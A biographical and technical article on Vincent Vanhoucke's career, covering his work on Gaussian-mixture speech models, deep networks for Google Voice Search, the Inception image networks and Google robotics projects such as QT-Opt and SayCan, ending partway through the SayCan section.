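# Vincent Vanhoucke: a career from speech recognition to Google robotics and Waymo

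## Education in Paris and at Stanford, and early work on speech recognition

Vincent Vanhoucke is a French-trained engineer who has worked successively on speech recognition, image recognition, robotics and self-driving cars. He spent about seventeen years at Google, where he helped bring deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) into the company's voice search and later founded its robotics research team. He now works at Waymo, the self-driving-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. His first research, at Stanford University and the speech company Nuance, looked at how to describe the sounds of speech with few enough numbers that a computer of around 2000 could process a caller's speech in real time.

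The official profile, Google Research's *Vincent Vanhoucke*, lists his degrees and projects but gives no dates for his posts. The months he joined Google and Waymo come from The Org's *Vincent Vanhoucke*, an entry in a company staff directory. The directory is not a careful source, since a second entry, also titled *Vincent Vanhoucke*, lists him as running the robotics division from October 2007, though he began at Google in speech. ITU's *Vincent Vanhoucke*, a speaker biography from the United Nations telecommunications agency, provides some support for the year of the Waymo move. It places him at Waymo when the Conference on Robot Learning was in its eighth year, which would be 2024, since the second conference took place in 2018.

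| Date | Degree or post | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Stanford doctorate | Engineering diploma, École Centrale Paris | Official profile confirms the degree; year unknown |
| December 2003 | Doctorate in electrical engineering, Stanford | Supervisor's own list of students |
| By May 2004 | Nuance Communications, Menlo Park | Address on a journal paper |
| By October 2005 | Ojos, the company behind Riya and Like.com | Patent applications |
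| October 2007 to June 2024 | Google | The Org alone for both months |
| From June 2024 | Waymo | The Org alone for the month; ITU supports the year |

École Centrale Paris is a selective French engineering school and is now part of CentraleSupélec, the name used in the directory. Robert M. Gray supervised Vanhoucke's PhD at Stanford. Stanford University's *Graduated PhD Students Supervised by R.M. Gray* (2015) lists him, with his name misspelt, under December 2003. Many of Gray's earlier students had written on vector quantization, which compresses a signal by replacing each piece of it with the nearest entry in a small codebook. Several who graduated between 2001 and 2003 applied mixtures of Gaussians to images. Vanhoucke applied them to speech, using a method that somewhat resembles a codebook. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vincent Olivier Vanhoucke* adds a second adviser, Ananth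 Sankar, who co-wrote the main papers with him.

### How a speech recogniser of about 2000 worked

Software first cut the sound into short overlapping slices, about a hundred per second, and reduced each slice to a list of numbers, usually 39, called features. These described how the sound's energy was spread across low and high frequencies and how that spread was changing.

The acoustic model then estimated how well each slice matched each possible speech sound. These sounds were more finely divided than dictionary phonemes, because the mouth shapes a vowel differently after a "b" than after an "s". In the mid-1980s, researchers began to keep a separate statistical profile of a sound for each context in which it occurs, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011). A hidden Markov model, a chain of states with a probability for each step from one state to the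 next, put the profiles in order and allowed for slow and fast speakers. The models had thousands of states. Matti Varjokallio and Mikko Kurimo of Helsinki University of Technology used 5,435 for English in *Comparison of Subspace Methods for Gaussian Mixture Models in Speech Recognition* (2007).

A language model supplied the other half of the evidence. It assigned a probability to each sequence of words, typically from counts of which words follow which in a large body of text, so that "a flight to Boston" scored above "a flight two Boston". Finally a search program looked for the word sequence W that made the following product largest, given the features X:

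p(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor came from the acoustic model and the second from the language model. No machine could try every sequence, so the program dropped unpromising ones as it went. On the telephone, it also had to finish while the caller waited, which left about a hundredth of a second to process each slice of audio.

The acoustic model for each state was a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, each with a centre and a covariance matrix. The matrix describes how widely each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With two features, each Gaussian looks like an oval cloud of points. The variances set its spread along each axis, and the covariance sets its tilt.

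Neural networks took over this part of the recogniser from about 2012. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, to reduce the error of the output. In a recogniser, the network takes in features and produces a probability for each state. Before about 2012, few people in speech recognition would have called themselves AI researchers, and Vanhoucke's degree was the normal way into the field. In Cerence's *Looking Back and Forward*, an industry veteran recalls that colleagues in 1995 all held degrees in electrical engineering and described their work as signal processing.

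### The thesis: mixtures of inverse covariances

Gaussian mixtures required a lot of computation and memory because of their covariance matrices. A full matrix for 39 features holds 780 separate numbers: 39 variances and 741 covariances. Most engineers therefore kept the variances and set the rest to zero, which gives a diagonal matrix that cannot represent correlations between features. Sim and Gales (2006) note in *Minimum Phone Error Training of Precision Matrix Models* that full matrices model speech well, but add so many parameters that diagonal ones had become common. Diagonal matrices do less harm than one might expect because engineers choose features that are only weakly correlated overall, although the correlations within a single state can still be strong.

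Vanhoucke's doctoral thesis, *Mixtures of Inverse Covariances* (2003), offered something between the two. Each Gaussian g gets its own inverse covariance matrix, but assembles it from a small stock of prototype matrices that all the Gaussians share:

Σ_g⁻¹ = Σ_k λ_kg Ψ_k

On the left, Σ_g is the covariance matrix of Gaussian g. On the right, the sum runs over the prototypes Ψ_k, and λ_kg is the weight of prototype k in Gaussian g. The weights are the only covariance parameters specific to each Gaussian.

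In a hypothetical model with 39 features and 10,000 Gaussians, full matrices need 7.8 million numbers and diagonal ones need 390,000. A scheme with ten shared prototypes needs 107,800, of which 7,800 are for the prototypes and 100,000 for the weights. These counts leave out the centres, which take the same space under every scheme.

| Covariance scheme (illustrative) | Numbers to store | Multiplications per Gaussian, per slice |
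|---|---|---|
| Full | 7,800,000 | 819 |
| Diagonal | 390,000 | 78 |
| Ten shared prototypes | 107,800 | 49 |

The last column depends on the choice of the inverse. To score a slice x, the recogniser needs the logarithm of the Gaussian's density, and the covariance enters that logarithm through its inverse:

log N(x) = c_g + (Σ_g⁻¹ μ_g)ᵀ x − ½ xᵀ Σ_g⁻¹ x

Here μ_g is the centre, and c_g is a precomputed constant. Substituting the weighted sum for the inverse matrix turns the last term into −½ Σ_k λ_kg (xᵀ Ψ_k x). The quantity in brackets does not depend on g, so the recogniser can compute it once per slice for each of the ten prototypes and reuse the results for all 10,000 Gaussians. Each Gaussian then requires 39 multiplications for the middle term and ten for the last. If Vanhoucke had built the covariances themselves from prototypes, he would have saved just as much storage but lost this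 shortcut.

Training uses maximum likelihood, choosing the prototypes and weights that make the recorded training speech as probable as possible. Varjokallio and Kurimo describe the usual procedure for this family of models, which alternates between fitting the weights with the prototypes fixed and refitting the prototypes with the weights fixed. Neither step can settle on a solution that is only locally best. However, some weighted sums of matrices do not define a bell curve, because the density would grow without limit in some direction. Vanhoucke and Sankar's implementation starts from prototypes that are each valid on their own. Varjokallio and Kurimo slightly preferred another version of the same formula, the precision-constrained model, which enforces validity through the weights and can leave its shared matrices untrained.

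### What the tests found

The claims grew stronger over about a year. Vanhoucke and Sankar (April 2003) reported in *Mixtures of inverse covariances* that the model clearly outperformed a diagonal one on a variety of recognition tasks with the same number of parameters per Gaussian. A second paper that year, *Variable length mixtures of inverse covariances*, let the number of prototypes vary between Gaussians, so that simpler ones could use fewer, and accuracy at a given level of complexity improved again. In the journal version of *Mixtures of inverse covariances*, Vanhoucke and Sankar (May 2004) reported that the model outperformed the diagonal one with far fewer parameters per Gaussian, and that it gave a better trade-off between speed and accuracy on a real-time recogniser. The trade-off is the more telling comparison, because anyone can speed up a recogniser by making its search drop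 more candidates, but it then makes more mistakes.

The journal paper lists the address of a "Speech R&D Group" in Menlo Park, where Nuance had its offices, so the real-time system was presumably Nuance's own. Tests of this kind change only the acoustic model in the recogniser, so they are good evidence that the new model made the difference. They do not show whether more callers got their flight times as a result, or whether Nuance ever used the method in a product.

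Varjokallio and Kurimo compared the precision-constrained model with diagonal and full matrices, which gives some idea of the size of the gain, although they did not test Vanhoucke and Sankar's version. They trained their Finnish system on only 21 hours of speech and scored it mainly by letter errors, because Finnish packs so much into a single word.

| Finnish test | Gaussians per state | Parameters | Letter error rate |
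|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 8 | 1.01 million | 4.50% |
| Diagonal | 16 | 2.03 million | 4.26% |
| Full | 8 | 10.51 million | 4.08% |
| Full | 16 | 21.02 million | 4.96% |
| 40 shared matrices | 8 | 1.06 million | 4.25% |
| 120 shared matrices | 8 | 2.14 million | 3.85% |

At about two million parameters, the shared matrices cut errors by a tenth relative to the diagonal model. Full matrices did worse with 16 Gaussians than with eight because there was too little speech to fit 21 million parameters, so sharing helped with scarce data as well as with slow computers. The benefit was smaller on English broadcast news, where 80 shared matrices with eight Gaussians per state gave a word error rate (words substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by words spoken) of 32.4%, against 32.5% for a diagonal model with 16, and used 23% fewer parameters. If Vanhoucke and Sankar's version behaved like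 its close relative, it made models usefully smaller but not much more accurate.

### Nuance and Like.com

Vanhoucke joined the original Nuance, which the research institute SRI International spun off in 1994. Its systems let people telephone an airline, for example, and get a flight's status by speaking the flight number. According to Xconomy, a competitor called ScanSoft bought the company in 2005 and took its name, so the later Nuance Communications of Massachusetts began as a different company.

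A company that sells in many countries has to store acoustic models for many languages and telephone conditions. In *Design of compact acoustic models through clustering of tied-covariance Gaussians*, Mao and Vanhoucke (2004) showed that models for different languages could share one set of prototypes. They also grouped similar Gaussians with the Lloyd algorithm, which assigns each item to its nearest group centre, recomputes the centres and repeats. The algorithm is a standard tool of vector quantization, and a Mark Mao also appears among Gray's doctoral students.

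The other paper, which Vanhoucke wrote alone, concerns rejection. When a caller coughs or asks for something that is not on the menu, a telephone system should ask again instead of acting on its best guess. A second recogniser can check the first, but running it on every call wastes computing time. In *Confidence scoring and rejection using multi-pass speech recognition*, Vanhoucke (2005) set out criteria for when a second pass is likely to help, and combined evidence from both passes into a single confidence score. This method clearly beat a simple two-pass system with little extra computation. Others at Nuance were working on similar methods. Kannan, Knill and colleagues (2009) hold a patent on selective second passes, *Selective multi-pass speech recognition system and method*, which does not list Vanhoucke as an inventor.

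By October 2005 he had moved from speech to image recognition. On 7 October, Ojos, the parent of the photo-search startup Riya, filed four patent applications that named Vanhoucke as one of eight inventors (*Riya patent applications for visual recognition and search technology*). They describe software that makes a photo collection searchable by recognising faces, clothing and any writing in the pictures. *Reading text in consumer digital photographs* (Vanhoucke and Gokturk, 2007) develops the text-reading part. Its system quickly picks out regions that might contain text and passes them through a series of recognisers, each with its own rejection stage. The approach is similar in spirit to that of the 2005 speech paper, since both do little processing on most of the input and use a confidence score to decide which parts need more.

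Riya launched the shopping site Like.com in November 2006. Entrepreneur's *Seeing Is Believing* (2007) describes how the software compared the images themselves, so a shopper who liked a handbag could find others that looked like it. Justia's *Patents Assigned to Like.com* lists Vanhoucke as the first-named inventor on a July 2007 application for finding people of similar appearance. Three more applications with his name date from 7 November 2007, a month after he joined Google according to the directory, so filing dates are only a rough guide to when he left.

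Google confirmed its purchase of Like.com on 20 August 2010 (Boulton, 2010, *Google Buys Visual Search Engine Like.com*). Vanhoucke had by then been at Google for nearly three years, so the purchase did not bring him there. Mike Cohen, a co-founder of Nuance, was already working at Google in Vanhoucke's former field when Vanhoucke arrived. Cohen recalled on the company's blog interviewing there in the summer of 2004 and joining soon afterwards to work on speech for mobile phones (Google, 2011). Cohen told Xconomy that part of the attraction was computing power, and in time data, on a scale that nobody else could offer for building bigger statistical models. It is unclear whether Cohen helped bring Vanhoucke to Google three years later.

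## Deep learning at Google: Voice Search and image recognition

At Google, Vanhoucke became technical lead of the team responsible for speech recognition accuracy. The team's recogniser still used Gaussian mixtures when Navdeep Jaitly joined as an intern in the summer of 2011. Jaitly was a student of the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. The two had just published competitive results on TIMIT, a small standard collection of recorded sentences, using a network that needed no hand-designed features. Vanhoucke (2013) recalled in his slides *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning* that three months of work at Google cut the word error rate on Voice Search by 10%.

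Speech researchers had tried neural networks in the late 1980s and largely given them up. The revival began in Toronto in 2009, and few people in the field expected much of it. According to the slides, Li Deng of Microsoft reviewed an early paper by Hinton's students, did not believe it, and asked for detailed tables of the errors as proof. By 2011 students from Hinton's group had interned at Microsoft, IBM and Google, so Google was one of several companies running much the same experiment. Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, thank Will Neveitt for starting the collaboration with Toronto, so the idea does not seem to have been Vanhoucke's. Vanhoucke is the last of the paper's four authors, after Patrick Nguyen and Andrew Senior.

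### How the hybrid recogniser worked

The new system was what engineers call a hybrid. It replaced only the Gaussian mixtures and kept the hidden Markov model, the language model and the search program.

The old recogniser first had to label the training speech. Most of the recordings had no transcripts, so the team used its output, kept the parts with high confidence scores, and matched every hundredth of a second to one of 7,969 states. People transcribed only the test recordings.

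The network took in eleven overlapping slices of sound, each described by its energy in 40 frequency bands, for a total of 440 numbers. Four layers of 2,560 units followed, then an output layer with one unit per state. The network had about 41 million weights, and the team set a third of them to zero because they were so small. In pretraining, each layer in turn learned to model the patterns in the layer below, without labels. Fine-tuning then trained the network to identify the state of the middle slice, adjusting all the weights with backpropagation, an algorithm that traces the error at the output back through the layers.

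The network's output is p(s | x), the probability of state s given the sound x. The search program needs the reverse, p(x | s), which is how well the sound fits the state. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(x | s) = p(s | x) × p(x) / p(s)

The term p(x) is the same for every state, so the program ignores it when comparing them. Each state's score is then the network's output divided by p(s), the share of training slices that belong to that state. Suppose silence fills 20% of all slices and a certain vowel state fills 0.1%, and for one slice the network gives silence a probability of 30% and the vowel 6%. Silence scores 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, and the vowel scores 0.06 / 0.001 = 60. The vowel is far more probable than usual, so the sound is strong evidence for it. Without the division, common states would be favoured twice, since the language model already favours common words. On Voice Search, the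 team found that it had to soften the division and tuned the amount together with the weight of the language model.

### Running the network on ordinary processors

A Gaussian recogniser can skip most of its acoustic model, because each state has its own Gaussians and the search needs only about 25 to 30% of the states at any moment. A neural network uses nearly all its weights on every slice of audio. A plain implementation of the network took 3.89 seconds to process one second of speech, which was too slow for voice search. Graphics processors were much faster when they could handle many slices together, but few computing clusters had them in 2011.

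In *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* (2011), Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao showed how to do the same job on standard Intel processors. Mark Mao presumably also co-wrote the 2004 paper at Nuance. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| Change | Time per second of speech |
|---|---|
| Plain implementation | 3.89 s |
| Hand-tuned loops | 3.09 s |
| Four multiplications per instruction | 1.36 s |
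| One-byte whole numbers, with processor instructions to suit | 0.47 s |
| Several slices at once | 0.36 s |
| Output units computed only for states the search needs | 0.26 s |
| Those output units also computed for several slices at once | 0.21 s |

The largest saving came from rounding. The team stored most weights as whole numbers from −128 to 127, which take one byte each instead of four. Rounding alone took 1.52 seconds, slightly longer than the tuned version above it, but it allowed the team to use an instruction on newer Intel chips that multiplies sixteen pairs of such numbers at once. The rounding errors had little effect because each unit compresses its total into the range from 0 to 1 before passing it on. The output layer was the other obvious target because it held 55% of all the weights. The last two rows assume that the search needs 30% of its units.

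These timings are for the network alone. In a test of the whole recogniser on 27,400 spoken queries and messages, the word error rate was 14.8% with rounding and 14.9% without. Nine in ten utterances took at most 0.90 times their own length to process, down from 2.91 times. Jaitly and colleagues used these methods to run their network in real time. The paper is the best evidence of Vanhoucke's contribution to the project, because he is its first author and had already worked at Stanford and Nuance on getting acoustic models to keep up with a speaker.

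### The error rates

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presents Google's results alongside those from Microsoft and IBM. It is a joint review by the groups that did the work, and Vanhoucke is eighth of its eleven authors. Switchboard, in the table, is a public collection of telephone conversations.

| Task | Group | Hours of training speech | Network | Gaussian mixtures, same data | Gaussian mixtures, more data |
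|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Search | Google | 5,870 | 12.3% | – | 16.0% |
| YouTube | Google | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | – |
| Switchboard, first test | Microsoft | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard, second test | Microsoft | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
| Broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | – |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences wrong) | Microsoft | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | – |

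Google's headline result, a 23% relative cut in the error rate on Voice Search, came from comparing the network with a Gaussian system that had much more training speech and used different features. More data cannot explain why the network did better, although the extra speech helped it indirectly, through the labels that the Gaussian system supplied. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the network and how much from the features. On YouTube, where the comparison was matched, the relative cut was only 9%, and almost half the words were still wrong. Training on whole utterances instead of single slices, and then combining the network with the Gaussian system, lowered the error rates a little further, to 11.8% on Voice Search and 46.2% on YouTube.

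Microsoft's experiments on Switchboard show that context and depth both mattered a great deal to the networks' accuracy. On the second test, a network with one wide hidden layer that saw a single slice at a time had an error rate of 26.0%, worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Adding the five slices on either side lowered the rate to 22.4%, and rearranging the same number of weights into seven layers, with pretraining, lowered it to 17.1%.

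Pretraining mattered much less, though it had inspired the revival and appeared in the title of Google's paper. Hinton and colleagues put its benefit on Switchboard at under one percentage point. By June 2013, Vanhoucke had gone further, telling an audience that deep belief networks, the models used for pretraining, had been the "spark" but had since turned out to be "essentially irrelevant". He gave more credit to data and to graphics processors, without which the first experiment would have taken a year.

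He was equally blunt about his own doctoral research. The slides list tricks that engineers had used to compensate for the flawed assumptions behind Gaussian mixtures, including "subspace methods (my thesis...sigh)" and semi-tied covariance, a related way of sharing parts of covariance matrices between Gaussians. Google's old Voice Search system used semi-tied covariance, so the network had outperformed a method closely related to the one in his thesis. He had more success with another early interest, multilingual speech recognition. At Nuance he had shared Gaussian prototypes between languages, and in 2013 he and colleagues including Senior and Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, published a network-based acoustic model for several languages. In the slides, he calls multilingual training one of the unexpected successes of deep networks.

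### Was Voice Search the first?

According to Google Research's profile, Vanhoucke "helped design and launch the first large scale production deep learning system", which powered Voice Search. In *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, published on 6 August 2012, Vanhoucke announced that people speaking to a phone with Jelly Bean, then the latest version of Android, were probably talking to a neural network, and reported a reduction in errors of over 20%. Wired's *How Google Retooled Android With Help From Your Brain* (2013) put the reduction at about 25% compared with earlier versions of the software, and described Vanhoucke as a researcher who "helped steer the effort".

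Microsoft has a rival claim with an earlier date. In *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, Knies (2012) announced on 14 June 2012 that the company had put deep networks into its Audio Video Indexing Service, which makes the speech in recordings searchable. Knies called this the first release of such an algorithm in a commercial product and reported 10 to 20% fewer errors than the best Gaussian systems and about 30% less processing time. IBM's entry in the joint review is a laboratory result on 50 hours of broadcast news, so IBM does not really have a competing claim.

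So Google was not the first company to sell or ship speech recognition with a deep network. The profile's claim depends on the words "large scale", while Vanhoucke's slides call the system the first "user-facing" one. Both qualifiers reasonably distinguish software built into Android phones from an indexing service for business customers, but neither company published user numbers to compare. Google also did not move all its speech products to deep networks at once. The transcription service of Google Voice, the company's telephone service, had used Gaussian mixtures since 2009. Beaufays (2015) reported the service's move to recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, only in August 2015, in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*.

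### DistBelief and the move to Google Brain

Training was still slow. One pass through the Voice Search data took about 321 hours on a graphics processor, and the full schedule of six passes came to roughly eighty days. Gaussian mixtures were much easier to train on a large cluster, because each machine could work on its own share of the speech.

Google built DistBelief to train one network on many ordinary machines. Each machine holds part of the data, works out a correction to the weights, and sends it to a central store, which adds it to the current values. The machines don't wait for one another, which keeps them all busy but means that some corrections are slightly out of date when they arrive. The profile lists DistBelief among the projects Vanhoucke worked on. The 2012 paper that introduced the system has twelve authors, including Dean, Senior and Mao but not Vanhoucke, so he was probably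 a user and contributor rather than one of its main designers.

By June 2013 he had left the speech team for one called Deep Learning Infrastructure. He later led research on vision and perception at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, according to an earlier version of his Google profile.

### GoogLeNet and the Inception module

The best image recognisers of the time were convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small square of weights, a filter, across an image and computes one number at each position. The results form a new grid, or channel, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Each filter in a later layer covers all the channels of the layer before, so a 5×5 filter applied to 192 channels needs 5 × 5 × 192 = 4,800 weights. Computation grows quickly as such a network gets larger, because doubling the number of filters in two successive layers quadruples the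 computation in the second.

In *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014), Szegedy, Liu and colleagues set out to build a larger network within a fixed limit of about 1.5 billion multiplications per image. They built it from Inception modules, each of which runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the resulting channels. This lets a module detect fine detail with small filters and patterns that span more of the image with large ones. A 1×1 convolution before each large filter condenses the many channels at each position into a few.

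The first module in their network, GoogLeNet, receives a 28-by-28 grid with 192 channels. The weight counts below follow from the sizes listed in the paper.

| Branch | Channels after reduction | Output channels | Weights | Weights without reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | – | 64 | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| 3×3 | 96 | 128 | 129,024 | 221,184 |
| 5×5 | 16 | 32 | 15,872 | 153,600 |
| Pooling, then 1×1 | – | 32 | 6,144 | – |

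In the 5×5 branch, the reduction from 192 to 16 channels takes 192 × 16 = 3,072 weights, and the 5×5 convolution from 16 to 32 channels takes 12,800. Together they need about a tenth of the 153,600 weights that a direct 5×5 convolution from 192 to 32 channels would need. The network applies these weights at all 784 positions, so the reduction avoids about 108 million multiplications per image in this branch of one of the nine modules. Pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, has no weights, but it passes on all 192 channels, so without the 1×1 convolution after it the output would grow with every module.

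The saving is similar to the one in Vanhoucke's thesis, since all 32 of the large filters reuse the same 16 condensed channels, but the idea did not come from the thesis. Christian Szegedy and colleagues credit the 1×1 convolutions to an earlier design called Network in Network, and say the architecture began as a case study by Szegedy. The paper lists nine authors, with Szegedy first and Vanhoucke eighth.

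### What the ImageNet result shows

ImageNet's annual competition asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. GoogLeNet won the 2014 classification contest with a top-5 error of about 6.67%, according to *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019). *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) lists 7 million weights for GoogLeNet, compared with 60 million for AlexNet, the 2012 winner, and 138 million for VGG, another 2014 entrant. Szegedy and colleagues claimed that GoogLeNet had twelve times fewer weights than AlexNet, but the layer sizes in their own paper also add up to about 7 million, which is closer to nine times fewer.

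A contest like this is good evidence of accuracy, because everyone has to label the same photographs, but weaker evidence of computational efficiency. The winning entry combined the outputs of seven networks, so it needed several times the limit of 1.5 billion multiplications set for a single network. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) notes that VGG, a plainer network built from 3×3 filters, came second in classification and first in localisation, where programs must also mark where the object is. Nobody can tell from a ranking why a design works. Szegedy and colleagues had derived theirs from a theory about networks with few connections, and they warned that it was "still questionable" whether the theory was the reason for its success.

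Vanhoucke co-authored the main follow-ups. Inception-v3, from 2015, replaced 5×5 convolutions with two 3×3 convolutions in a row, which cover the same area with 18 weights for every 25 in the original. It was about as accurate as the network behind the best result in the 2015 contest. That network used residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. The Inception-v4 paper of 2016 combined the two approaches. The shortcuts made training much faster but improved accuracy only slightly, according to the abstract on the earlier Google profile. A combination of four networks, three of them with shortcuts, reached an error of 3.08%, less than half the winning figure from 2014.

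Vanhoucke also co-wrote two papers in this period on uses beyond the contest. He helped produce a public collection of about 380,000 YouTube clips for training and testing software on video, in which people had marked the position of objects once per second. He also worked with crystallographers on recognising whether a protein sample had formed crystals, which researchers need to work out the protein's structure. Their networks labelled more than 94% of the test images correctly, whichever laboratory they came from.

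### TensorFlow, the Udacity course and honours

DistBelief's successor was TensorFlow, software that Google released in 2015 so that anyone could build and train neural networks. Vanhoucke is one of about forty authors listed alphabetically on the paper that introduced it, so the order doesn't show who did what. He also gave a series of lectures on deep learning for the online school Udacity, which introduced over 100,000 students to the subject, according to the Google profile. That number presumably counts enrolments, and many people who enrol in free online courses never finish them.

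The IEEE Signal Processing Society lists the joint review by Hinton and colleagues as the winner of its 2022 *Signal Processing Magazine Best Paper Award*, which Vanhoucke shared with his ten co-authors. IEEE is the main international society of electrical engineers, and the award is for a paper "of exceptional merit and broad interest". It honours the article and the four groups behind it, so it does not support Google's claim to have been first with a product. IEEE also made Vanhoucke a Fellow in its class of 2025, "for contributions to deep learning applied to perception and robotics". The list of Fellows still gives his employer as Google.

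## Leading robotics research at Google Brain and Google DeepMind

After working on image recognition, Vanhoucke turned to robotics. According to his Google profile, which gives no date, he founded the company's robotics research team. The team probably formed in 2017 or a little earlier, because he helped launch a conference on robot learning that November and co-wrote at least two papers on robotic grasping in 2018. In 2017 he was a principal scientist at Google Brain, and an MIT Technology Review speaker page also lists him as director of Google's robotics research.

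He gave his reasons in an email interview with The Spoon, a news site about food technology. He said deep learning had made computer vision good enough for a robot to work in a messy, changing room, and the remaining problem was connecting what a robot sees with what it does. He wanted robots to learn that connection because engineers could not write rules for every situation in a home. He also expected robotics to improve computer vision. Animal eyes evolved to guide action and are especially good at detecting motion, whereas the image recognition systems of the time learned from pictures without having to act on them.

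### The Conference on Robot Learning

Google hosted the first Conference on Robot Learning in Mountain View on 13–15 November 2017. In *A Summary of the First Conference on Robot Learning*, Vanhoucke and Saldaña (2017) described it as an attempt to bring machine learning and robotics researchers together for a single programme of talks. It sold out, with 350 researchers and 74 papers. Sergey Levine and Ken Goldberg, both professors at the University of California, Berkeley, were co-chairs, and Vanhoucke edited the papers with them (*Proceedings of the 1st Annual Conference on Robot Learning*, Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, 2017).

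Levine and Goldberg also worked with Vanhoucke's team. Levine co-wrote all the main papers below. Goldberg and Vanhoucke co-wrote several papers on finding hidden objects, including one on a robot that digs through a heap to reach a particular item.

Vanhoucke was also a founder of the Robot Learning Foundation, which organises the conference. ITU still listed him as the foundation's president after he moved to Waymo, but his Google profile now lists him as a past president. His own contribution is clearer in these roles than in most of the team's research, because few people shared them.

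### QT-Opt: learning to grasp by trial and error

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) described a robotic grasping system that took a new picture after every small movement, up to 20 times per attempt, so the robot could follow a ball that rolled away. Most grasping systems of the time looked at a scene once, chose where to grip and carried out the whole movement without looking again.

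The robot learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. It received 1 for lifting an object above a certain height and 0 for failing, minus 0.05 for each step along the way to encourage speed. A neural network with 1.2 million weights estimated Q(s, a), the total reward to expect if the robot takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as it can. Training moved each estimate towards a target:

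target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the latest step, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the robot pushes a block clear of its neighbours. The reward for the push is −0.05, but the best next action now has an estimated value of 0.8, so the target is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.67. If the network had valued the push at 0.4, training raises that estimate. Over many attempts, a successful lift also raises the estimated value of the earlier moves that made it possible. The robots learned in this way to separate blocks and to knock over a ketchup bottle before picking it up, although nobody had programmed either behaviour.

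A gripper can move in infinitely many ways, so the program could not compare every action. It drew 64 actions at random, kept the six with the highest Q-values, fitted a bell curve to those six and drew 64 more from the curve. The usual alternative was to add a second network that proposes actions, but Kalashnikov and colleagues considered such pairs of networks too unstable to train at this scale.

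Seven robot arms made about 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, practising on roughly 1,000 objects. A simple scripted routine that succeeded 15–30% of the time provided the first examples. The learned policy (the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action) took over once it succeeded 50% of the time. The robots checked their own success by dropping each object and comparing pictures, so they could practise at night and at weekends.

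| Method | Grasps used in training | Success, objects returned to bin | Success, emptying a bin: first 10 attempts | Success, emptying a bin: all 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | 580,000, plus 28,000 with the latest policy | 96% | 88% | 76% |
| QT-Opt | 580,000 | 87% | – | – |
| Earlier method | 900,000 from its own study | 78% | 76% | 72% |
| Earlier method | 400,000 from QT-Opt's data | 67% | – | – |

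The 96% success rate is a strong result because it comes from 714 attempts on objects that the robots had never practised on. The extra 28,000 grasps helped greatly by exposing cases where the network overestimated its chance of success. However, the robots put each object back, so they could keep leaving the difficult ones. When one arm had to clear 28 objects from a bin in 30 attempts, it succeeded in only two of five trials, often failing because the last few small objects were stuck in a corner. The arms used in the tests had also collected the training data, in the same kind of bin. The trials therefore show that QT-Opt could handle new objects, but they give little evidence about how it would perform in new rooms and none about tasks other than grasping.

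Learning to grasp took more than half a million attempts, a large number for one skill. Vanhoucke also co-wrote a 2018 paper on training mainly in simulation, which reduced the number of real grasps needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to 50. Even with less real-world practice per skill, a household robot would still need hundreds of skills and a way to choose among them.

### SayCan: choosing skills with a language model

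A large language model learns from text how people do household tasks, but not what a particular robot can do. It may suggest cleaning up a spilled drink with a vacuum cleaner, for example, even if the robot cannot use one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a system that limits the model to a fixed set of skills and combines its suggestions with the robot's own experience.

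For each skill, the language model scores how likely the skill's description is to come next in a plan for the user's request. A second model uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. It learned this by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its estimate of future reward is also an estimate of that probability. The robot multiplies the two numbers and carries out the skill with the largest product.

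Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while no sponge is in view. These numbers are invented:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there if it used only the language model's scores, and it would go to the table if it used only the success estimates. Multiplying the two leads it to choose "find a sponge". It does that, adds the step to the plan and scores the options again. Now that the sponge is in front of it, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, well above the other options. The process ends when "done" scores highest.

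Multiplication makes sense if a failed skill contributes nothing and a successful one has a probability of helping equal to the language model's score. The second assumption is only roughly true, because the score measures how natural a phrase is as the next line of text.

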